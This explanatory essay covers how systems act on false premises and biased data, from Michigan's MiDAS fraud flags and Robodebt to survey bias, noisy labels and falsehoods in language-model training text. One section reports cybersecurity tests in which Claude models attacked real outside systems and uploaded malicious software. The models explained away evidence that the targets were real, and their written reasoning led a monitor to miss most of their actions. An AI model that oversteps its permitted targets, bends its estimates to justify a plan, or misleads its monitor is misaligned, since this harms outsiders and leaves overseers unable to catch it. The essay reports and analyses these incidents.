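Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to find fraud in benefit claims. Between October 2013 and August 2015 it flagged 53,633 cases. The state reviewed 22,427 cases decided by computer alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

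The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5 percent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and claimed benefits for the other seven would then appear to have earned wages all quarter and hidden them while claiming.

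The 72 percent figure covers only the cases with staff involvement, so it does not explain the 93 percent. A reversal does not prove innocence, because the agency reversed an averaged case unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often did not. In August 2017 the agency announced that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

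### Models that were told they were in a simulation

People can also give a system a false premise in its instructions. During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models from the AI company Anthropic broke into real outside systems after being told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic examines the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, and the instructions did not state which systems they were allowed to attack.

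Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to attack real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. On that account, the models resembled the heater with bad thermometers. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its main evidence was what they said they believed.

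In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Early on, the model wrote that a website's bot defences smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that the upload would be wrong if the site were real, then decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. When security companies' scanners later installed the software, the model took the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

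To find out whether the model could have recognised the evidence, researchers showed separate copies of it each output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1 percent that way. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the instructions in the incident had already supplied an answer. Still, the gap is very large, and it shows that the model had the knowledge to interpret the outputs.

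The researchers also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the site was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the site might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. Adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22 percent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

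An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and found mixed evidence, including genuine security certificates and some replies that seemed too fast. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica. A separate copy judged that 66 percent of the same evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model had originally judged that 31 percent did. The model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when researchers replayed that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time.

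Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, but it assumed it had permission because it could reach the company's website from the exercise and the name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Extra evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but an explicit notice that access was forbidden stopped it. Its false premise was closer to a mistake about what people wanted than to one about its surroundings. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also mistook outsiders' machines for part of the exercise. It had first tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented it.

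Anthropic judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and had been reckless, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has engaged METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate independently.

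The company could not find a single cause for the bias. It suggests that models may have learned to assume they were in a simulation because many of its training environments are simulations, so the assumption was usually right. They may then have carried it over to cases where it was wrong, as the car trained only in Pittsburgh might.

The false premise also spread to a system meant to catch such behaviour. An automated monitor that Anthropic ran on the Mythos 5 record flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

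### When should a system doubt what it was told?

A reasoner that explains away evidence against a false premise is also at fault, even if somebody else supplied the premise. The instruction to Mythos 5 was a claim about its surroundings, and the model kept receiving evidence about those surroundings. Reasoning correctly included weighing that evidence. The model's software would have harmed no outsiders in a real simulation, so its reasoning might seem correct, but only if the premise was fixed.

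Believing the instruction at first was reasonable. Suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 99 to 1. It then meets a series of independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign changes the odds to 99 to 2, so the model should still be 98 percent sure and can fairly carry on believing what it was told. After seven signs the odds are 99 to 128, and the real internet has become the likelier explanation. A model that dismisses each sign and goes back to 99 percent will never get there. (If it had started at exactly 100 percent, no number of signs could have moved it.)

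A model should often stop even when the chance that its target is real is well below 50 percent. If an action could seriously harm strangers and checking takes little effort, a small chance that they are real is reason enough to check. When researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent or less to fit its plan, though it had no new evidence about the target.

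However, a model that questioned every instruction would be of little use, because most instructions are true. It is also hard to test whether a model doubts at the right time. In a later simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that they were in a simulation, so it is uncertain how often these models would do the same on the real internet.

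The earlier systems were far less able to detect a false assumption. The hospital software received patients' diagnoses but could not test whether cost was the right thing to predict. The Robodebt program had access to recipients' own declarations, which in the worked example would have shown no pay in 13 fortnights. It used them to detect a mismatch, but none of its rules treated a mismatch as evidence that pay was uneven. Unless the recipient explained the difference, the program treated the average as correct. It makes little sense to call such a program biased in the way Anthropic calls Mythos 5 biased, because it could not have weighed the evidence differently.

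The officials who ran Robodebt could have questioned its premise. They had the 2014 analysis, the lawyers' advice and the tribunal's decisions, but they kept the premise, which makes them a closer parallel to Mythos 5 than their software is. Their department also once had a practical way to question it, because officers asked recipients and employers about a mismatch before claiming a debt. The savings the government expected from Robodebt depended on cutting most of that work.

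## Why does more data make a biased system surer instead of more accurate?

Another million tax files would not have made Robodebt's debts more accurate, because the program would have averaged those too. Similarly, suppose a clerk recording tosses of a fair coin writes down every head but forgets one tail in five. From 100 tosses, the clerk will record about 50 heads and 40 tails, so heads will make up about 55.6 percent of the records. Anyone who sees only the records will think the coin favours heads.

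How sure they are depends on how many records they have. Statisticians usually report an estimate with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95 out of 100 such studies would capture the true value if the method's assumptions hold. For a share p in n records, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A hundred times as many records make this interval ten times narrower. They do nothing to its centre, which stays near 55.6 percent.

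| Records | Typical 95% interval for heads | Chance that the interval contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.8% to 65.3% | About 80% |
| 1,000 | 52.5% to 58.6% | About 6% |
| 10,000 | 54.6% to 56.5% | Practically zero |

The small study is just as biased as the large one. Its interval usually contains the true value only because the margin for random error is wide enough to cover the bias too.

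### The closest model that the system allows

Many fitting procedures use maximum likelihood, which means they choose the version of the model that makes the actual records most probable. More records normally bring the estimate closer to the true version, if the model includes one. When the model is misspecified, meaning its assumptions are false and no version is true, the estimate settles on the version closest to the process that generates the records.

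"Closest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If g(x) is the frequency with which outcome x really turns up in the records and f(x) is the probability that the model gives it, then

D(g‖f) = sum over all outcomes x of g(x) × log(g(x)/f(x))

The divergence is zero if f and g are identical, and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping f and g generally changes the result.

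Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) explain why this quantity matters. Maximum likelihood picks the f with the highest average log probability per record. As records accumulate, that average approaches a constant minus D(g‖f). The constant is the same for every f, so the f with the highest average is the one with the smallest divergence. For the exact conditions, the notes cite Halbert White's 1982 *Econometrica* paper on misspecified models.

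Bayesian methods, which start with a prior probability for each hypothesis and update it as records arrive, behave similarly. Suppose an inspector knows that a factory makes two kinds of coin, fair ones and loaded ones that land heads 60 percent of the time. The inspector thinks the two equally likely and trusts the clerk. The records show 55.6 percent heads, which neither kind of coin would produce, but the loaded coin fits them better, with a divergence of 0.0041 against 0.0062 for the fair coin. After 100 typical records, the odds favour the loaded coin by 1.2 to 1. They rise to 8 to 1 after 1,000 records and to about 1.5 billion to 1 after 10,000.

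The coin is fair, and the inspector considered that possibility, but became nearly certain of the other one because neither hypothesis allowed for a forgetful clerk. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, writes that the estimate converges to the best approximation to the truth. When the recording is faulty, the estimate converges to the best approximation to the records, which can be further from the truth than another hypothesis on the list.

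The theory has some exceptions. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the probability may stay spread over several hypotheses without ever settling on one, which can happen if two are equally close to the records. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the convergence result to models too flexible to describe with any fixed number of quantities. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave examples in which convergence needs further assumptions.

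A misspecified model can also give the wrong margin of error. The sandwich estimator, described in the Stanford notes, corrects this by calculating the margin from the variation actually seen in the data. The corrected interval has the right width but is still centred on the closest allowed model.

### Why a zero prior is permanent

The inspector could add a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair and the clerk forgets one tail in five. This hypothesis predicts 55.6 percent heads, so it would become more probable relative to the other two with every batch of records. Even if the inspector initially thought it a million times less likely than the loaded coin, he would judge the two equally likely after about 3,400 typical records.

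If the inspector gives the third hypothesis a prior probability of zero, no number of records can raise it. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Berk's result and Kleijn and van der Vaart's therefore both depend on which hypotheses the prior includes. The estimate moves to the closest of those, even if that one fits badly. Designers usually assign a zero without meaning to, by leaving a possibility out, as the Robodebt rules left out uneven pay.

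Including the right hypothesis may still not be enough. A coin loaded to land heads 55.6 percent of the time, with a perfect clerk, would produce the same records as a fair coin with the forgetful clerk. If the inspector starts out thinking the loaded coin is ten times as likely, the odds will still be 10 to 1 after a billion records, because each record is equally probable under both hypotheses.

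### How a tiny bias can cancel a huge sample

In a survey, the usual false premise is that people who answer are like people who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, measured the damage with what he called the data defect correlation, ρ. This is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes it. If supporters and opponents of a candidate are equally likely to respond, ρ is zero. Meng's identity is

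sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where f is the share of the population in the dataset and σ is the population standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. The identity is exact for any dataset in which the recorded answers are accurate, because it only rewrites the left-hand side.

For the coin, the population is all the tosses, and the clerk records 90 percent of them. The square root of 0.1/0.9 is 1/3, and the correlation is also 1/3. With heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, σ is 1/2 for a fair coin. The product of the three is 1/18, or 5.6 percentage points, which is the gap between 55.6 percent and 50 percent.

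The same identity shows how much a biased dataset is worth. A simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, has an average squared error of about σ²/m if it contains m people and the population is much larger. The biased dataset has a squared error of ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ². Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

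For the clerk's records, m is 0.9/(0.1 × 1/9), or 81. No matter how many millions of tosses the clerk watches, an estimate of the share of heads from these records is about as accurate as one from 81 perfectly recorded tosses.

Meng applied this to polls before the 2016 US presidential election. By his own very rough guess, all the polls together had gathered answers from up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He estimated ρ from a large election survey whose answers he could compare with the actual votes, and got about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. The effective sample size is then

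0.01 / (0.99 × 0.005²) ≈ 404

so 2.3 million responses were worth about 400 random ones. The correlation looks negligible, and so does the behaviour that would produce it. If the electorate were evenly split, it would be enough for 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters to answer polls and 1.05 percent of everyone else. But the polls would then put Trump's support at 47.5 percent instead of 50. A researcher who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 of a percentage point, when a sample of 400 has a margin of 5 points.

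The calculation assumes that people answered honestly, did not change their minds and did not appear in several polls. Meng thought that violations of these assumptions would only reduce confidence further. If the difference in response rates were a tenth as large, the effective sample size would be much larger, at 40,000, but that is still a loss of about 98 percent.

Random sampling avoids the problem because it keeps ρ very small, typically around 0.00005 for an electorate of that size. Meng argues that without random sampling, if ρ stays fixed as the population grows, the error grows relative to what random sampling would produce, in proportion to the square root of the population. He calls this the Law of Large Populations.

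The statistician Roderick Little disputed this emphasis in a 2023 comment, which Dominic Ricottone's wiki summarises. Little wrote the bias as (1 − f) multiplied by the difference between the average inside the sample and the average outside it. For the coin this is 0.1 × (55.6 − 0), again 5.6 points, because every toss the clerk left out was a tail. The two formulas give the same error, but Little's has no separate term for population size. If f and ρ stay the same, Meng's formula also gives the same error in percentage points for a town as for a country. The margin of error is smaller for the country, so the bias looks larger beside it.

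More data can also reduce bias if it covers most of the population. Meng compares a random 1 percent survey, with a 60 percent response rate, to an administrative dataset covering 80 percent of the population. The administrative dataset is more accurate unless its data defect correlation is at least 26 times as large as the survey's. If the dataset covers only half the population, that threshold falls to about 13 times. With a data defect correlation of 0.05, an estimate based on half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than one based on 400 random responses.

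### Three surveys of the same vaccinations

We can rarely calculate ρ, because that requires knowing the true average. The Covid-19 vaccination campaign in the United States was an exception. State and local offices reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) how many doses they gave, and several surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

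| Survey | How it found people | Typical number of responses | Error in May 2021 | Error if the CDC count was up to 5% off | Random sample with a similar error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14 to 20 points | About 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 11 to 17 points | About 13 |
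| Axios–Ipsos | A panel recruited by post | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 points | About 140 |

The last column comes from setting σ²/m equal to the squared error, with σ at about one half. The results are rough, especially for Axios–Ipsos, where chance could account for much of the error in a single wave. Bradley and colleagues, who also allow for the surveys' weighting, calculate an effective sample size below 10 for Delphi–Facebook in April 2021 and a loss of more than 99 percent in effective sample size for Household Pulse by May.

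The confidence intervals did not reveal this. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on the researchers' graph and were far from the CDC count. Axios–Ipsos had the widest intervals, and they contained the CDC count in 10 of its 11 waves.

All three surveys gave more weight to under-represented groups, but Delphi–Facebook weighted only by age and gender, not by education or race. Even after weighting, its sample under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. This gap explains only part of the error, because Household Pulse did weight by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points.

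The surveys' recruitment methods seem to have mattered more. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. When the researchers reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave from March using only Delphi–Facebook's variables, its error grew by a point, to an overestimate of 2 points. Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 11 points too high at the time.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the researchers checked also missed the CDC figure. In India, an international edition of the Facebook survey and a smaller survey by the polling firm CVoter overestimated vaccination in 2021. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) calculates a median effective sample size of 2 for the Facebook survey, which had about 25,000 responses a week, and 9 for CVoter, which had about 2,700.

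The people who ran the American Facebook survey accepted that it overestimated vaccination but disputed the conclusion that its size was worthless. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to an earlier draft of the critique, which had put the survey's effective sample size at 20, that 20 people could not rank the 50 states by vaccination rate. In simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did for one week in late March, when the survey's ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They had designed the survey to detect local changes quickly, and a constant bias cancels out when weeks or states are compared with each other.

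Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's ranking of states moved closer to the CDC's between March and May. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.31 to 0.78. But the survey's bias had grown from only a few points in January, so it also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani report strong rank correlations over time within each state, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since the total number of vaccinated people could only go up. A dataset's effective sample size depends on the question it is used to answer. The Facebook survey was nearly useless for estimating the national vaccination rate but considerably better for ranking states.

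Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the framework does not account for people who misreport whether they have been vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, so their figure includes any misreporting. They acknowledge that this makes ρ a general index of data quality rather than strictly a correlation between answering and being vaccinated.

### Wrong labels that cancel and wrong labels that don't

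More data does overcome some kinds of bad data. Suppose a clinic wants to treat everyone whose chance of having an illness is above 50 percent, and it learns those chances from past records. A careless clerk flips 20 percent of the labels at random, turning ill into healthy and healthy into ill equally often. The share of similar patients whom the records show as ill is then

recorded chance = 0.2 + 0.6 × true chance

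A true chance of 65 percent becomes 59 percent and a true chance of 40 percent becomes 44 percent, but 50 percent stays at 50. Everyone above the 50 percent cut-off stays above it, so the best rule for deciding whom to treat is unchanged. This holds at any flip rate below one half, provided the flips are unrelated to the patient. At exactly one half the labels contain no information, and above one half they reverse the rule.

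Random flips do slow learning. The 65 percent patient is now 9 points from the cut-off instead of 15, so the clinic needs nearly three times as many records to be equally sure which side the patient is on. The flips also move all the stated probabilities towards 50 percent, which makes them wrong even though the decisions based on them are right.

The outcome is different if the errors go in one direction. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), worked out the best rule for the faulty records when a share a of true positives appear as negatives and a share b of true negatives appear as positives. Measured on the true chance, the cut-off moves from 1/2 to

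(1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

If a and b are equal, the cut-off is still 1/2. Suppose that in one group of patients, doctors miss 30 percent of those who are ill and never diagnose a healthy person. With a at 0.3 and b at zero, the cut-off for that group becomes 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent. A patient with a 65 percent chance of being ill then has only a 45.5 percent chance of being recorded as ill. The clinic would treat this patient in a group with accurate records but not in this one.

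The next table gives the chance that the clinic decides correctly about the 65 percent patient if it follows the majority of records for similar patients.

| Records of similar patients | Accurate labels | 20% of labels flipped at random | 30% of ill patients recorded as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94% | 82% | 32% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 97% | 18% |
| 1,001 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 0.2% |

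More records make up for random flips, but with missed diagnoses they make the clinic less likely to treat the patient correctly, because they lead it to the wrong answer more reliably. With only 25 records, the clinic would sometimes treat the patient correctly by luck. Language models show a related contrast between training on text with random errors and training on text with coherent ones. Averaging the verdicts of several judges fails in the same way as adding records if the judges all miss the same patients.

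If one-sided errors depend only on whether the patient is ill, patients within the group stay in the right order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) shows the same for sorting particle signals in astronomy, where a system can learn the best ranking from such labels and only the cut-off goes wrong. But the order between groups can change. A patient with an 80 percent chance of illness in the under-diagnosed group has a recorded chance of 56 percent and would rank below a patient with a 60 percent chance in the other group. A hospital that gives places to the highest scores would therefore choose the wrong person.

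The correction is simple if someone knows the error rate. In the under-diagnosed group, the clinic should treat patients whose recorded chance is above 35 percent, because 35 is 70 percent of 50. In experiments on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues' corrected methods reached more than 88 percent accuracy even with 40 percent of the labels corrupted. But the clinic could not find the 35 percent cut-off by testing different values on held-out records with the same missed diagnoses, because a 50 percent cut-off would appear to make the fewest mistakes on those records.

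### Perfectly calibrated to the wrong records

Checking the clinic's probabilities against its records would not reveal the problem either. When the system gives patients in the under-diagnosed group a 45.5 percent chance of illness, the records will show that 45.5 percent of them are ill, although the true figure is 65 percent. The system is therefore perfectly calibrated against the records. With more data, its probabilities match the records more closely, which looks like an improvement.

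The coin inspector could get the same false reassurance. A model that gives heads a 55.6 percent chance will predict the clerk's next thousand entries very well. Anyone betting on what the clerk writes down should use that figure, but someone betting on the coin itself should use 50 percent. The inspector cannot tell from the records whether 55.6 percent is the coin's chance of landing heads or only the clerk's chance of recording it.

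Surveys have the same limitation. Meng points out that nobody can estimate the data defect correlation directly from the sample alone, because it depends on how people who responded differ from people who did not, and the sample includes only those who responded. Delphi–Facebook collected 4.5 million responses between January and May 2021, but Bradley and colleagues could measure the error in its estimates only because health offices had counted the doses separately.

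## When do language models absorb the falsehoods in their training text?

The dose counts that exposed the vaccine surveys have no equivalent in the first stage of training a language model, which developers call pretraining. The model learns only from text, much of it from the public web. It receives the opening of a passage and gives a probability to each word that could come next (strictly, to each token, which may be a word or part of one). If it gave probability p to the word that actually follows, its loss is

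loss = −log(p)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its outputs, to reduce the average loss. This is again maximum likelihood, with the text as the records, whether or not the text is accurate.

Suppose that in a collection of text, the words "the capital of Australia is" are followed by "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, and that nothing earlier in the passages shows which is coming.

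| Probability for "Canberra" | Probability for "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 |

A language model gets the lowest training loss by reproducing the error rate of its training text. A model that almost always gives the true answer can have a higher loss than one that splits its probability evenly between the true and false answers.

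Usually something in the passage helps a model predict whether the true or the false answer comes next. If "Sydney" is given as Australia's capital mostly in casual posts, a model can learn to give "Canberra" a much higher probability after an opening that reads like an encyclopedia. But the model has still learned a regularity in the text, which would also raise the probability of a falsehood written in the style of an encyclopedia.

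Some theoretical work defines errors without considering whether statements are true. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore makes no error when it repeats a false statement from Wikipedia. Any statement that isn't in Wikipedia counts as an error, even if it is true.

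### Errors of guessing and errors of copying

Language models often state falsehoods that appear nowhere in their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the DeepSeek-V3 model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and the paper proves that pretraining would produce them even if every sentence in the training text were true.

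The proof turns the model into a judge of statements. Half of the statements it judges are true ones from the training source, and half are errors drawn at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then, for any pretrained model,

share of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × (share of statements it misjudges) − V/E − δ

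where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often the training source does. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by closing it.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the text, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it misclassifies about half of the statements. If we exclude the answer "I don't know", V/E is 1/364 and the formula gives an error rate of about 99.7 percent, the same as for a random guess. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the training text very poorly and have a high loss.

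A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear only once in a text to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many documents give it.

These errors come from missing information and can occur without a false premise. Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from the text as a separate factor, which they call "GIGO", and see no need for a formal theory of it, because a model that copies false sentences is like any other system trained on wrong labels. The two kinds of error also tend to differ in how consistently they recur. DeepSeek-V3's guesses changed from one attempt to the next, much like random error, whereas a falsehood repeated in thousands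 of documents should recur every time.

Early evidence that language models copy falsehoods came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021 to test how far models repeat common human misconceptions. The models did repeat them. Since then developers have added more post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Kalai and colleagues report that this reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can recognise those errors, but this kind of post-training helps less with falsehoods that the raters also believe, or that are so obscure that nobody asks about them.

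According to the paper, guessing has persisted because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that gives that answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering improves a model's expected score only when it is more than 90 percent sure. This would discourage guesses about birthdays, but it would do little about copied errors, because a model trained on many documents that repeat the same false claim has strong statistical grounds for being sure of it.

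### The same problems, solved rightly and wrongly

It is hard to tell from ordinary text whether pretraining alone favours the true version when documents contradict one another, because true claims may also be more frequent or better written. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed those differences by generating the text. A program wrote 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

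In one version of the text, the errors were random. For example, the correct simplification of 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, and a random slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. In another version, the errors were coherent, with the same false rule applied to every problem of a type. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5.

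Krestnikov then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch on each version. These transformers had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov trained each size four times from different random starting points.

Earlier studies usually compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong one. This is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose there are ten possible wrong answers and the model cannot predict which one the text will contain. A model that merely reproduces frequencies gives the correct answer 50 percent and each wrong answer 5 percent, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model gives truth no advantage. Krestnikov's measure therefore adds up the probabilities of every wrong answer that the program could have produced:

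share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a model that only reproduces these frequencies scores exactly 50 percent, no matter how many wrong answers are possible.

| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons won against one wrong answer | Random errors: share for the correct answer | False rule: share for the correct answer | False rule: share when both answers are equally long |
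|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest model assigned 59.0 percent to the correct answer, nine points more than frequencies alone would explain. On a separately generated set of problems, the figure at the same model size was 59.4 percent. The one-against-one comparison would have suggested an advantage about four times as large, and would have shown an advantage at every model size.

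The low shares for the smaller models do not mean that they favoured errors, because small models also assign some probability to answers that never occurred in the text. When Krestnikov trained models on related arithmetic problems with no wrong solutions, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 99.7 percent of the probability to the correct answer, but the smallest assigned it only 64.1 percent. In the separate set of problems, models with 12 million parameters or more showed an advantage for correct answers.

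The true rules had no advantage over the false ones at any size. The false rules' answers were slightly shorter on average, and a shorter string gets more probability because the model multiplies fewer numbers below one. When a problem's two answers had equal length, the share for the correct answer was close to 50 percent.

The difference also appeared in the models' answers. Krestnikov gave the models 500 problems and checked their answers by computer. The 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors got 52.8 percent right, and those trained on false rules got 35.5 percent. This comparison is harder to interpret than the shares, because a correct answer can rank first simply because the wrong answers are split among many forms.

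Random errors did not overwhelm the correct answers, even when they were more common. With four random errors for every correct solution, the largest model gave the correct answer a share of 36.1 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from reproducing frequencies. When the errors followed the same false rule, the model favored the false answer more often as the rule became more common. It rated the false answer higher in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did. The one-against-one comparison is fair here because a false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem. The clinic's random flips and missed diagnoses differed in the same way.

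A similar test on Wikipedia suggests that the result is not limited to mathematics. Krestnikov made false copies of 20,000 paragraphs, using the same replacements throughout, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models gave the true paragraph a higher probability than the false one in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of comparisons, no better than chance.

The models did favor the correct answer over one false rule, which added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication in an arithmetic problem and left every later step correct. The correct answer had a share of 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million, although there was only one wrong answer per problem and the answers were equally long. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result. Consistency was enough to keep the models in these experiments from favoring the truth over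 most of the false rules, but some other property of a rule must matter too.

### Why Krestnikov withdrew the compression explanation

The paper's title still suggests an explanation that its author no longer defends. A model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it, because a compression program can give short codes to the words the model rates as likely. The rules of algebra are short and account for thousands of correct solutions. Random errors follow no such rules, so a model has to store them one at a time. If training favours whatever compresses best, it should favour truth over random errors, but not a true rule over an equally short false one.

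This predicts that a false rule does worse the longer its description is. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov claimed to have confirmed the prediction by using several false rules per type of problem and choosing among them at random. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the correct answer won 79 percent of comparisons instead of 47 percent. But its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The models had only split the remaining probability between two wrong answers, which made each easier to beat.

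A second test used a single false rule that added one of several stored numbers to a product. The first factor determined which number was added. A rule with 64 stored numbers takes longer to describe than a rule with one, so the correct answer's share should have risen as the list of numbers grew. The table shows that share at a model size of 86 million parameters.

| Numbers stored in the false rule | Share against the one wrong answer in the text | Share against every wrong answer the rule could give |
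|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

The middle column rises as the compression explanation predicts, but the last column doesn't. A model that has not learned the list spreads its probability over many of the stored numbers, so comparing the truth with only one of them counts the difference as an advantage for the truth. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that this advantage grows with the length of the false description, that coherent errors fall below 50 percent for a reason other than length, and that the advantage appears at every size. Compression may still explain the difference between random and coherent errors, but no experiment in the paper measures compression.

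### Errors that a model can predict

The result did depend on whether the model could predict which wrong answer was coming. In a further experiment on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov always scored the correct answer against the same kind of list, with about 17 or 18 wrong answers per problem. Only the method of choosing a wrong answer from that list for the training text varied. In the case that was easiest to predict, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten amounts to add to the correct product. Krestnikov then tested the models on problems that had not appeared in training.

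| How the text picked its wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula using every number in the problem, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 48.6–49.2% |
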